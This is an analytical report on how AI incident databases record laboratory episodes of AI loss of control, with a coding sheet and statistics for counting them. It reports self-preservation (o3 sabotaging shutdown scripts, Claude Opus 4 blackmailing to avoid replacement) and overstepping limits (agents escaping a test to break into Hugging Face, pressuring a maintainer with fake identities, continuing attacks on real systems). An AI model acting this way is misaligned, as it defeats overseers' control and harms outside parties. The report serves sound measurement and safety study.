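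| Model | Sabotaged runs out of 100, with the instruction | Sabotaged runs out of 100, without it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 7 | 79 |
| OpenAI codex-mini | 12 | 30 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 1 | 6 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 9 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

When o3 sabotaged the shutdown, it usually overwrote the script that would have turned the machine off. In one run it instead redefined the command the script relied on, so that the command printed "intercepted".

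Headlines about models defying orders fit only the runs that included the instruction to allow shutdown. o3 disobeyed in 7 per cent of those runs, in this one artificial setting. The 79 per cent figure comes from the runs without the instruction, so it is not a rate of disobedience. In those runs, o3 had a maths task to finish and a warning that a shutdown was coming, but nobody had told it which took priority.

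Palisade later wrote a longer paper covering thirteen models. The philosopher David Thorstad summarises it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a critique of arguments about AI and shutdown. He reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs after the researchers told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

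Thorstad accepts that this is some evidence of resistance in some current systems. His objections are to using it as evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe:

- The models weren't doing anything that could cause significant harm.
- The paper was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4.
- Other researchers had removed the resistance by clarifying the instructions further.

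The last objection rests on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar experiment, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the team told Gemini in advance that it should comply with a shutdown, Gemini complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its written reasoning showed it looking for a way to finish the maths or save its progress. The team then stated that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained that the way to comply was to continue requesting the next task. Compliance rose to 100 per cent and stayed there when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the clearer instructions, over 500 runs each.

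The 84 per cent is not comparable with Palisade's figures, although the two experiments look alike. Palisade counted successful sabotage, whereas the DeepMind team counted any action other than an immediate request for the next task as a failure, even if the model only looked through its files before complying. Gemini could therefore sabotage no runs in Palisade's test and still fail 16 per cent of the time in DeepMind's.

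Gemini's output also often included doubts about whether the situation was real. In 89 per cent of the runs where the model failed to comply despite the advance warning, the output questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The DeepMind team concluded that the experiment was better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of a drive to survive. They didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and they warned that resistance might return in a modified version of the test.

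One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the team had missed what was worrying. If a model works out that being switched off would stop it finishing a task, it has followed the reasoning that people fear, whether or not it wants to survive. Clear instructions can override that reasoning in one case, the commenter argued, but nobody can list every such case in advance. Someone from the DeepMind side replied that the results fit a narrower explanation, in which the model is simply trying to finish its task. Palisade hypothesized something similar in 2025, that training on maths and coding problems may have rewarded models for getting round obstacles more than for following instructions.

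For someone counting events, the model's motive matters less than the operator's intention. If an office agent disabled a shutdown script because its instructions were confusing, the operator would still have had trouble stopping it. But behaviour only counts as loss of control if it goes against what the operators wanted, and that is unclear in Palisade's runs without the instruction. The 7 runs in which o3 had permission to stop and sabotaged the script anyway are better evidence.

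### One experiment in two records

AIM holds at least two hazard records that draw on Palisade's tests, and both combine them with something else.

The OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* merges Palisade's shutdown tests with the work of Sean Heelan, an independent researcher who used o3 to find a previously unknown security flaw in the Linux operating system. The two findings share little beyond the model, and Heelan's result is not evidence of whether o3 obeys its operators. The summary mentions "controlled tests", and the attached explanation notes that nobody reported any harm, so the hazard label is correct. But the summary omits Palisade's figures and doesn't explain that there were two versions of the instructions.

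The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* covers the same tests, along with a blackmail experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. AIM's software labelled this a hazard too.

The two records therefore cover three distinct experiments, one of them twice. A forecaster would get two by counting records and four by counting every experiment mentioned in each record. Only two of the three experiments involve resistance to operators. AIM checks for duplicates by comparing a new event with similar existing summaries, but the overlap here would have been hard to detect that way because each summary also contained unrelated material.

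Web searches found no third AIM record of Palisade's tests, but one may exist, because AIM's software generates its own titles and might leave out "Palisade" or "shutdown". Searching for the models' names as well as the laboratory's is more likely to find every copy.

### Claude Opus 4's blackmail test

Anthropic reported the blackmail experiment in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025. Fortune (2025) described the setting as a fictional scenario in a pretend company. The model worked there as an assistant and had access to emails. Some implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and others that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair.

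HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) gives more detail about the design. Anthropic had prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals and had deliberately limited its choices: "The model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". According to Anthropic, Claude strongly preferred ethical ways of preserving itself, but the scenario was built so that none would improve its chances.

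The Decoder reports that the model chose blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when it had learned that its replacement would have similar values. This figure, the one people usually quote, is the rate for one version of a scenario with two possible outcomes. It isn't the rate at which Claude blackmails engineers, or even does so when threatened with replacement, because a less restricted scenario would have left it other things to try.

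AIM's summary keeps only part of this. It attributes the behaviour to "research experiments", so a careful reader can tell that it happened in a laboratory. It doesn't mention that the company was fictional or that Anthropic had restricted the options, and it leaves out the 84 per cent figure. It calls the result "unexpected autonomy", which is an odd description of a choice between two outcomes that the researchers had set up. The structured fields are more misleading than the text. They list workers as affected stakeholders and psychological harm as one of the harm types, although the only worker under threat was a fictional character in the emails.

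AIM's software probably combined the tests because journalists had already done so. The Hindustan Times' *AI models bypassed explicit orders to shut down, say researchers* (2025) is mainly about Palisade. It covers those tests well, giving the results for both versions of the instructions and noting that the behaviour occurred in testing environments. Its one sentence on Anthropic says that Claude had attempted to blackmail an engineer, but doesn't mention the fictional company used in the test. Because an article that covers one experiment well can still be a poor source for another it mentions in passing, the forecaster has to find a separate first-hand document for each.

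Academic summaries need the same check. Thorstad describes a supervisor who plans to shut Claude down at 5 p.m., and he cites a separate paper alongside the system card. HuffPost describes an engineer and a replacement system but mentions no deadline. The two descriptions probably come from different versions of the test, so a percentage from one shouldn't be attached to the other.

AIID stores the HuffPost article as report 5267 and the Hindustan Times article as report 6140. Neither page shows a linked incident, whereas the page for The Telegraph's CAPTCHA article links to Incident 498. Editors may have filed the first two articles as issues, which would explain the missing links and be correct under the current guide. The pages don't display a report type, but a forecaster can check it in AIID's downloadable database. For now, neither article adds to a count of incident numbers.

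### The Air Force drone that never flew

The best-known story of an AI system attacking its operator describes an experiment that nobody ran. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. In his account, a drone was trained to destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final approval. Because the training rewarded destroying the sites, the drone attacked the operator when the operator refused permission. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it attacked the communication tower the operator used to send orders.

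The society's published notes introduced this as "one simulated test". The War Zone, a defence news site, reproduced the passage and asked the Air Force for details because it was unclear when the test had taken place or whether the simulation had been entirely virtual. TweakTown's headline, *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, presented the death as real, although the article underneath described a military simulation.

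On 2 June the society added a correction. PolitiFact's fact-check *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) reports that Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) notes that outsiders can't verify every simulation the Air Force has run, but that the original source has withdrawn the claim and no evidence for it remains.

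The story began as a hypothetical scenario. The conference notes described it as a simulation, and a headline then reported it as a fatal accident in a training exercise, but neither the simulation nor the accident had happened. The correction came quickly but did not reach every copy. Tuquero examined an Instagram video, posted on the day of the correction, that still presented the simulation as real. The War Zone changed its headline, but the article's web address still describes an Air Force test.

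Web searches found no record of the drone story in AIID, AIM or AIAAIC. Such searches can miss records, so a forecaster who needs certainty would also need to use each database's own search tool. If AIID has no record, its rule against thought experiments worked. AIM could reasonably have admitted the story as a hazard, and AIAAIC as a controversy. The story is still a useful test of the tracing procedure, because anyone who stopped at an early news article would have recorded a simulation, and only the corrected notes show that no simulation took place.

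### Four ways in

Some laboratory episodes enter a database because its rules admit them, and the software describes them correctly. One example is the OECD's record *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors*. According to its summary, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail, deception and cheating in high-pressure simulations, and no real-world harm occurred. AIM's software labelled it a hazard. The record needs no correction, and a forecaster interested in ordinary use can exclude it after reading the summary.

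Lost context is harder to restore, because the record may not show that anything is missing. The loss can also start with the people closest to the event. OpenAI's paper left out the researcher's help with the CAPTCHA, and Hamilton described a thought experiment as a test. A first-hand document is therefore reliable only after the forecaster has looked for later clarifications from the same people.

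Duplication also affects events that did harm outsiders. AIM has at least three records that mention the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The main record, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July. The OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), dated two days later, is about a bill that politicians proposed in response, but AIM's explanation for the record is based on the original break-in. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), dated 16 August, mentions the break-in as background to a reorganisation at OpenAI.

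A simple search for rogue OpenAI agents would return all three records, so a careless forecaster would count one break-in three times. AIM's four-day limit on adding articles can explain the August record but not the one about the bill, which appeared well within the limit. The software evidently classified the political response as a new event, which AIID's editors would not normally do. To count AIM's records correctly, a forecaster should give each episode an identifier and link every record to its episode, or to several episodes where AIM has merged unrelated work.

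Old records are a problem mainly in AIID, whose editors wrote Incident 498 more than three years before the current guide. Atherton and McGregor's priorities for cleaning up older records are mostly about consistent labels: replacing uninformative "Unknown" tags, merging duplicate names and moving products out of fields meant for companies. They don't include rechecking whether an old incident meets the current harm test. Incident 498 could therefore keep its number indefinitely while editors file a similar test from 2026 as an issue. A forecaster comparing the two years has to apply the current questions to the older records by hand.

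## Sorting records by setting and consequence

A yes-or-no column headed "real" fails to separate laboratory episodes from other events because "real" can mean that the behaviour happened at all, that the system was in ordinary use, that somebody outside suffered, or that nobody staged the event. o3 did sabotage Palisade's shutdown script, but in an artificial test and without consequences for anyone else. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also began in a test, but it damaged another company's systems. Two coders who both read the sources correctly could disagree about the break-in, one marking it "not real" because it began in a test and the other marking it "real" because of the damage.

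### A coding sheet

A sheet with separate columns removes that conflict.

| Field | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Where did the behaviour take place? | Hypothetical; simulated; connected test; ordinary use; unclear |
| Outside effect | What happened to people, organisations or systems outside the test? | None; contact without harm; near harm; harm; unclear |
| Elicitation | How far did the operators seek the behaviour? | Instructed; set up; enabled; unprompted; unclear |
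| Evidence | How good are the sources? | A; B; C; D |

In ordinary use there is no test, so the system's own user counts as an outsider.

Elicitation needs several grades because testers can influence a system without telling it what to do:

- Instructed: the operators told the system to do it.
- Set up: they built a situation that made the behaviour likely, as Anthropic did when it left Claude a choice between blackmail and replacement.
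- Enabled: they removed safeguards or assigned a related task, but did not seek this behaviour.
- Unprompted: they did none of these things.

The evidence grades describe what the forecaster found when tracing the record. Grade A is a first-hand account confirmed by someone with separate access to the facts. Grade B is a first-hand account alone, and grade C means the forecaster found only second-hand reports. Grade D is for stories that the original source has withdrawn, such as the one about the Air Force drone.

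Each row also needs an event identifier, the date the forecaster copied the record, and a separate judgement on whether the behaviour was loss of control. That judgement depends on what the operators intended, so a coder can't infer it from the amount of harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of the computers that run its live service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models or datasets it hosts, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and informed law enforcement. It did not yet know which model the agent ran on.

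Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI (2026) says it had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment, with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. The models reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services.

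The setting is a connected test, and the outside effect is harm. OpenAI intended to keep the models off the internet, but coders should record the actual setting because that is the one outsiders were exposed to.

Elicitation is harder to code. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only within the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and as something "no human directed". The test did put pressure on them. Before the break-in, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. "Enabled" is the best answer, because OpenAI created the conditions without seeking an attack on another company.

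The evidence for the break-in deserves an A. OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on the main facts despite having different interests, and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own log of more than 17,000 events. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the break-in, but OpenAI's timeline runs from May to 19 July, so a forecaster who also coded the earlier or later activity would have less independent confirmation for it.

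The agents also left the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in and used other people's accounts without permission, so the event is clearly loss of control. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly confirmed case in which AI models, acting by themselves from start to finish, broke into the systems of an organisation that had no part in the test. A rule that excluded every event that occurred during testing would exclude this one.

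Such a rule would also have produced strange results during July. Hugging Face's announcement did not mention a laboratory, because the company didn't know one was involved. AIM's first record of the event, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, doesn't mention one either. A forecaster would have counted the break-in until 21 July and then deleted it, although the damage to Hugging Face was the same. On the coding sheet, OpenAI's announcement changes the setting but not the outside effect.

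An insurer and a regulator can use the same sheet for different counts, and some counts should still leave the event out. An insurer who covers businesses using commercial agents could select only records from ordinary use, which would exclude the event because the research model that drove most of the activity was never meant for release. A regulator who wants to know how often AI systems harm outsiders without being told to should select harmful events from every setting and exclude those that someone directed.

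### Other tests that reached outsiders

Several tests disclosed that summer show why the other distinctions matter. The evaluation behind AIID's entry 1633 took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, with fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

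AISI found no resulting harm, so a yes-or-no harm field would give this event the same value as a shutdown test in which no outsider was at risk. "Near harm" is more accurate, because a person independent of the agents stopped the malicious code. The elicitation code should again be "enabled". AISI hadn't told the agents to deceive anyone, but it also hadn't told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

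A third case did cause harm, although the model may not have been evading anyone. In a statement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the environment. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. The outside effect is harm, and the elicitation is "instructed" because the model was following its instructions, though against the wrong target. The loss-of-control column should probably be marked "unclear".

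Anthropic reviewed its own records and found similar cases, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, and that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

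Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these accidental connections from AISI's test, in which the agents had internet access by design. The coding sheet puts both kinds, and OpenAI's case, under "connected test", so coders should note how each connection came about. AISI granted it, a misconfiguration created it in Anthropic's and Irregular's cases, and only OpenAI's models made it themselves, by defeating the barrier meant to contain them.

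The table applies the sheet to these events and to some older ones. The o3 row covers only the runs in which Palisade had told the model to allow the shutdown.

| Event | Setting | Outside effect | Elicitation | Evidence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Connected test | Harm | Enabled | A | Yes |
| AISI's cybersecurity test | Connected test | Near harm | Enabled | B | Yes |
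| Irregular's exercise | Connected test | Harm | Instructed | B | Unclear |
| GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker | Connected test | Contact without harm | Enabled | B | No |
| o3's shutdown test | Simulated | None | Set up | B | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4's blackmail test | Simulated | None | Set up | B | Yes |
| The Air Force drone | Hypothetical | None | Not applicable | D | No |
| Summer Yue's emails | Ordinary use | Unclear | Unprompted | C | Yes |

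Some of these answers are disputable. For example, a coder could argue that o3's maths task was too artificial to show resistance to anyone's real wishes. With separate columns, that dispute affects only the loss-of-control entry, and the forecaster still knows the setting and the harm.

### AIM's labels on one event

At least ten AIM records mention the Hugging Face break-in, and the labels AIM's software gave them don't agree. A forecaster who used these labels instead of coding the break-in would therefore get different answers from different records. The main record, the OECD's entry of 21 July, is classed as an incident, and the attached explanation gives the sensible reason that the models had compromised another company's infrastructure.

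The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) is classed as a hazard. Its title and summary describe a break-in that disrupted Hugging Face's work, but according to the explanation for the label, no harm had occurred. The record is nominally about a new mode that lets OpenAI's coding agent work by itself for days. OpenAI attributes the break-in to a cybersecurity evaluation, so AIM's software probably merged a product story with background about the earlier event. The OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), also labeled a hazard, covers articles about a purely experimental study of deception. A forecaster who filtered by "hazard" would therefore retrieve both an experiment that harmed nobody and a description of a real break-in.

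AIM's business function field, which is its closest equivalent to a setting field, is no more consistent. The main record has "ICT management and information security", the record from 20 July has "other", and the Codex record has "research and development".

Repeated and merged events also cause problems. AIM's software added four records of the break-in between 25 and 28 July, starting with the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) and ending with the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). Another of the four, the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dates the break-in to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. A forecaster who matched records by date would count that record as a new attack.

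In August the software merged events at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into one record, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). In September it merged the break-in with the takeover of a German programming wiki in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026). Coders need to split merged records into separate rows before answering the questions, because one set of answers cannot describe two events.

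The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one main record for the break-in, *Incident 1604* (2026). By November it had 12 attached reports, including statements from both companies, and its title places the event in a cybersecurity evaluation. This record is a much better starting point, although a forecaster still has to read the reports to fill in the elicitation and evidence columns.

### Machine labels on AIID's site

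Many AIID records also carry labels based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a scheme for classifying AI risks. Mylius (2025) describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* how he produced these labels with a language model. The model processes the reports attached to an incident, assigns a risk category, and classifies the main cause as human or AI, the outcome as intentional or not, and the timing as before or after deployment. Mylius also used the tool to rate the severity of harm. His spot-checks suggested that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents, and he advised readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative.

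Mylius's tool also produced the labels on the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate site whose labels may differ at any given time from those in the AI Incident Database (AIID). In July 2026, AIID showed MIT labels for 988 incidents, but its numbering passed 1,600 that month, so hundreds of records had no MIT labels. A forecaster who uses these labels should note which site they came from.

*Incident 498*, the CAPTCHA test, shows how unstable these labels can be. In April 2025 the AI Incident Database listed it as post-deployment and under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". By August 2026 those labels had changed to pre-deployment and to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The labels for cause (AI) and intent (intentional) had stayed the same.

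The new timing label is an improvement, because MIT's definition of post-deployment requires end users and the people running GPT-4 were evaluators. The new risk category is more debatable. GPT-4 did deceive a worker, but MIT's fraud category covers people using AI to gain an advantage over others, and nobody was trying to defraud the worker. The old category doesn't fit well either, because the deception served the evaluators' instructions.

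It isn't clear why the labels changed. According to update notes from the AI Incident Tracker (2025), a new version of the tool reclassified the tracker's whole dataset in June 2025. That could explain the change if AIID's site later imported the new labels, but the notes don't confirm that it did.

The effect is large for a forecaster who searches by category. A search for "AI pursuing its own goals" and a filter for post-deployment records would both have included Incident 498 in April 2025, but both would exclude it in August 2026. Comparing the results, they would count one fewer such case, even though AI systems' behavior had not changed.

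One record matters because the category is so small. The AI Incident Database's July 2026 figures put 261 incidents in the broad domain of AI safety, failures and limitations. Of these, 253 were in the subcategory for systems that lack capability or robustness. That leaves at most 8 for all the other subcategories in the domain, including "AI pursuing its own goals":

261 − 253 = 8

Returning Incident 498 to that subcategory would raise the count by an eighth if all 8 belonged to it, and by half if only 2 did.

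A search by MIT category also misses records without MIT labels, such as the November copy of Incident 1604, the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if every record had labels, "pre-deployment" would be an imperfect substitute for the setting field, because laboratories also test models that are already on the market.

### The MIT tracker's validation study

In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative tested how well language models could label incidents for its tracker. The study included ten AIID incidents, one from each of MIT's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers classified all ten independently, then agreed on an answer for each label. The researchers compared these answers with labels from eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker used at the time.

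For ratings with a natural order, the study used quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two reviewers scored 0.31 on severity of harm ("fair" on the usual scale) and 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act ("moderate"). Four of the eight models scored below zero on the EU risk levels, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict.

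After the researchers revised the instructions for that task, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the reviewers on all five types of label. It was also the most consistent model when they repeated the same task, giving the same answer 94 per cent of the time on average, against 69 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results are encouraging for a pilot, but the researchers measured the improvement on the same ten incidents they had used to develop the new instructions. With only ten incidents, one changed answer moves the exact-match score by 0.10 for labels with one rating per incident. The researchers plan to run a larger study with incidents held back for testing, then relabel every AIID report in the tracker, so forecasters can expect its labels to change again.

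The study can't establish whether the tracker correctly identifies AI pursuing its own goals, because the sample probably contained no such case. Only two of the ten incidents came from the AI safety and failures domain. If the researchers had picked them at random from the 261 on AIID's site, the chance that at least one fell outside the large subcategory for poor capability or robustness would have been

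1 − (253/261 × 252/260) ≈ 6 per cent.

Ten records would be too small a sample even if all of them were rare cases. A model that correctly labelled ten genuine cases of AI pursuing its own goals could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 26 per cent, because a model with that error rate would get all ten right about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

False alarms are an even bigger problem for a rare category. If a model wrongly assigned 1 per cent of the other 980 incidents to the category, it would add about 10 false cases to at most 8 genuine ones, so more than half of the category would be wrong. A test on ten ordinary incidents would show no false alarms about 90 per cent of the time, because 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

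The reviewers could also use only the reports stored in AIID. This made the comparison with the models fair, since the models had the same material. But if the reports omit something important, as they do for the CAPTCHA test, the reviewers and the models can assign the same wrong label.

### Coding with two people

The relevant records are few enough that two people can code them all by hand. The machine labels can help find candidates, as long as the search also covers unlabeled records.

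The coders should start by saving a copy of the data. AIID offers its complete database as a download, and its incident pages link to their edit history. For AIM, the coders can save each entry's page. The file names should include the date, because even good records change. An early Japanese version of the Hugging Face record, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), had a short editor's note that gave 22 July as the record's creation date. By November, the note had become a longer timeline that ran to late September and no longer mentioned that date.

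Next, both coders practise on a few records that won't enter the count and revise any definition that confuses them. Then each codes every remaining record alone, using the same traced documents. If they discuss a record before both have finished, their agreement no longer measures how clear the sheet is.

For each column, they then calculate Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement they achieved with the agreement they would expect by chance:

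κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose they code 100 records for outside harm, and each finds harm in 10. They agree on 5 of those records, and they also agree that 85 others show no harm. Their observed agreement is 90 per cent, which looks excellent. But two people who each picked 10 records at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly about records without harm. Kappa is therefore

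(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

which is only moderate. Of the 15 records in which either coder found harm, they agreed on 5. Both figures belong in the published results, because the records with harm are the ones that a forecaster will count.

Plain kappa suits setting, whose categories have no natural order. Weighted kappa is better for outside effect, because confusing "near harm" with "harm" is less serious than confusing "none" with "harm". "Unclear" doesn't fit in that order, so the coders should leave records coded "unclear" out of the weighted calculation and report how many there were.

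With two coders, every disagreement is a tie. They should write the rules for settling ties before they start, so that nobody can choose a rule for its effect on the total:

- Record the actual setting, even if the testers intended another.
- Record the most serious outside effect that the evidence supports.
- Judge elicitation for the particular behaviour being counted. OpenAI asked its models to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face.
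- Treat training runs inside a company as laboratory settings.
- Prefer a first-hand document to a news report, and a later correction to the original.
- Give one event identifier to each connected course of action. The break-in at Hugging Face is one event, even though it involved accounts on other services, and so is AISI's case, since the institute states that its 19 actions were not separate incidents. Anthropic's three are separate unless further evidence connects them.

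If the coders still disagree after applying the rules, a third person who hasn't seen their answers can decide. If the documents don't contain the answer, the entry should be "unclear", and the forecaster should calculate the count both with and without those records. The published file should include the export date and keep both coders' original answers beside the final one.

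## How far laboratory episodes inflate the count

Laboratory episodes make up roughly 2 per cent of the AI Incident Database (AIID), judging by the closest available label, so they barely affect a count of all AI incidents. Their share of loss-of-control records is unknown but could be many times higher, because laboratories deliberately test whether models resist shutdown or deceive their operators, while news reports of the same behaviour in ordinary use are still fairly rare.

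Nobody seems to have published an audit of the loss-of-control records in AIID or the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). In the closest measurement, a quarter of the AIID records for 2025 on chatbots and self-harm described safety tests.

### The share across the whole database

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker classifies only 2 per cent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as pre-deployment, and no more than a few per cent in any year. AIID's counts for an earlier batch of these labels cover 988 incidents, of which 958 were post-deployment, 22 were pre-deployment and 8 were neither.

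22 ÷ 988 ≈ 2.2 per cent

The label probably misses some tests of models that were already on the market. But even if the true share were three times as high, removing every laboratory episode from 1,600 incidents would still leave about 1,500.

Some of those episodes should stay in a count of harm anyway. The AI Incident Database has separate records for two of the cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached real companies. According to one record, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a company whose domain matched that of a fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. In four runs it kept attacking after recognising that the target was probably real.

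Norman, an image-captioning system, is a better candidate for removal. Researchers at MIT trained it in 2018 on captions about gruesome deaths to show how biased data produces skewed results. It is Incident 41 in the AI Incident Database. According to notes on the record, the experiment harmed nobody and the system was never in real use.

### Why a rare category can be much worse

Suppose a database holds 1,600 records, and 16 of them (1 per cent) are laboratory episodes that don't belong in the count. If a search for loss-of-control behaviour returns 40 records, including all 16, then laboratory episodes make up 40 per cent of the results.

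- Share of the whole database: 16 ÷ 1,600 = 1 per cent
- Share of the loss-of-control records: 16 ÷ 40 = 40 per cent

Only 24 of the 40 records are genuine, so the raw count is two-thirds too high. The other 16 records would hardly matter in a larger category. Added to 384 genuine cases of fraud, they would make up 4 per cent of the total.

The result depends on how concentrated the laboratory episodes are. If only 8 of the 16 concerned loss of control, the search would return 32 records and the share would be 25 per cent. If they were spread evenly across the database, the share would again be 1 per cent. An even spread is unlikely because news reports of wrongful arrests usually follow real arrests, whereas Palisade's shutdown tests and Anthropic's blackmail test made the news because researchers had published an experiment.

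AIID's real numbers are smaller than the invented ones. At most 8 of the 988 incidents in that earlier batch of labels belong to "AI pursuing its own goals", the MIT category closest to loss of control, though the site doesn't display the exact count. The same data include 22 pre-deployment incidents. If 3 of those belonged to the category, they would make up at least 3 in 8 of its records.

The category also seems to be uncommon elsewhere. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset that also draws on news, sorts incidents into similar groups. AI pursuing its own goals isn't among the six most frequent, which range from lack of capability or robustness (19.78 per cent) to privacy breaches (5.92 per cent), so its share must be below 6 per cent.

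### The closest measurement

Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots mishandled US users' conversations about self-harm. They wrote a program that passed each AIID record to a language model, which judged whether the people and event matched the question and estimated how many instances of harm the record covered.

By default, the model received an incident's title, description and named parties, but none of the attached reports. It also had instructions to answer "indeterminate" rather than "false" when in doubt. A search like this can find candidates quickly, but it can't recover context missing from the summary.

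Three of the 12 full matches for 2025 (25 per cent) were safety tests. Another three were composite stories, which brings the contaminated share to 50 per cent.

The researchers ran a similar search on part of AIM, limited to US events involving chatbots or content generation and certain kinds of harm. The table compares the two databases before and after cleaning.

| Database and count | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
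|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID, individual cases only | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIM, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| AIM, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

The raw counts exaggerated the trend as well as the total. Both AIID matches for 2024 were individual suicides, so all the contamination fell in 2025 and doubled the apparent growth. AIM's 2025 count fell from 77 to 3, but most of that reduction can't be attributed to laboratory episodes, because Mengesha and colleagues removed composite stories and duplicates together and don't say how many of the 77 were tests.

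The effect on the estimated number of harmful instances was far larger. The model's estimate rose from 2 for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite stories accounted for nearly all of the increase. One used an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assessed chatbot characters on several platforms that appeared designed to promote harms including suicide. The safety tests contributed almost nothing to this total. Anyone adding up victims or instances should therefore check the records with the largest numbers before looking for experiments.

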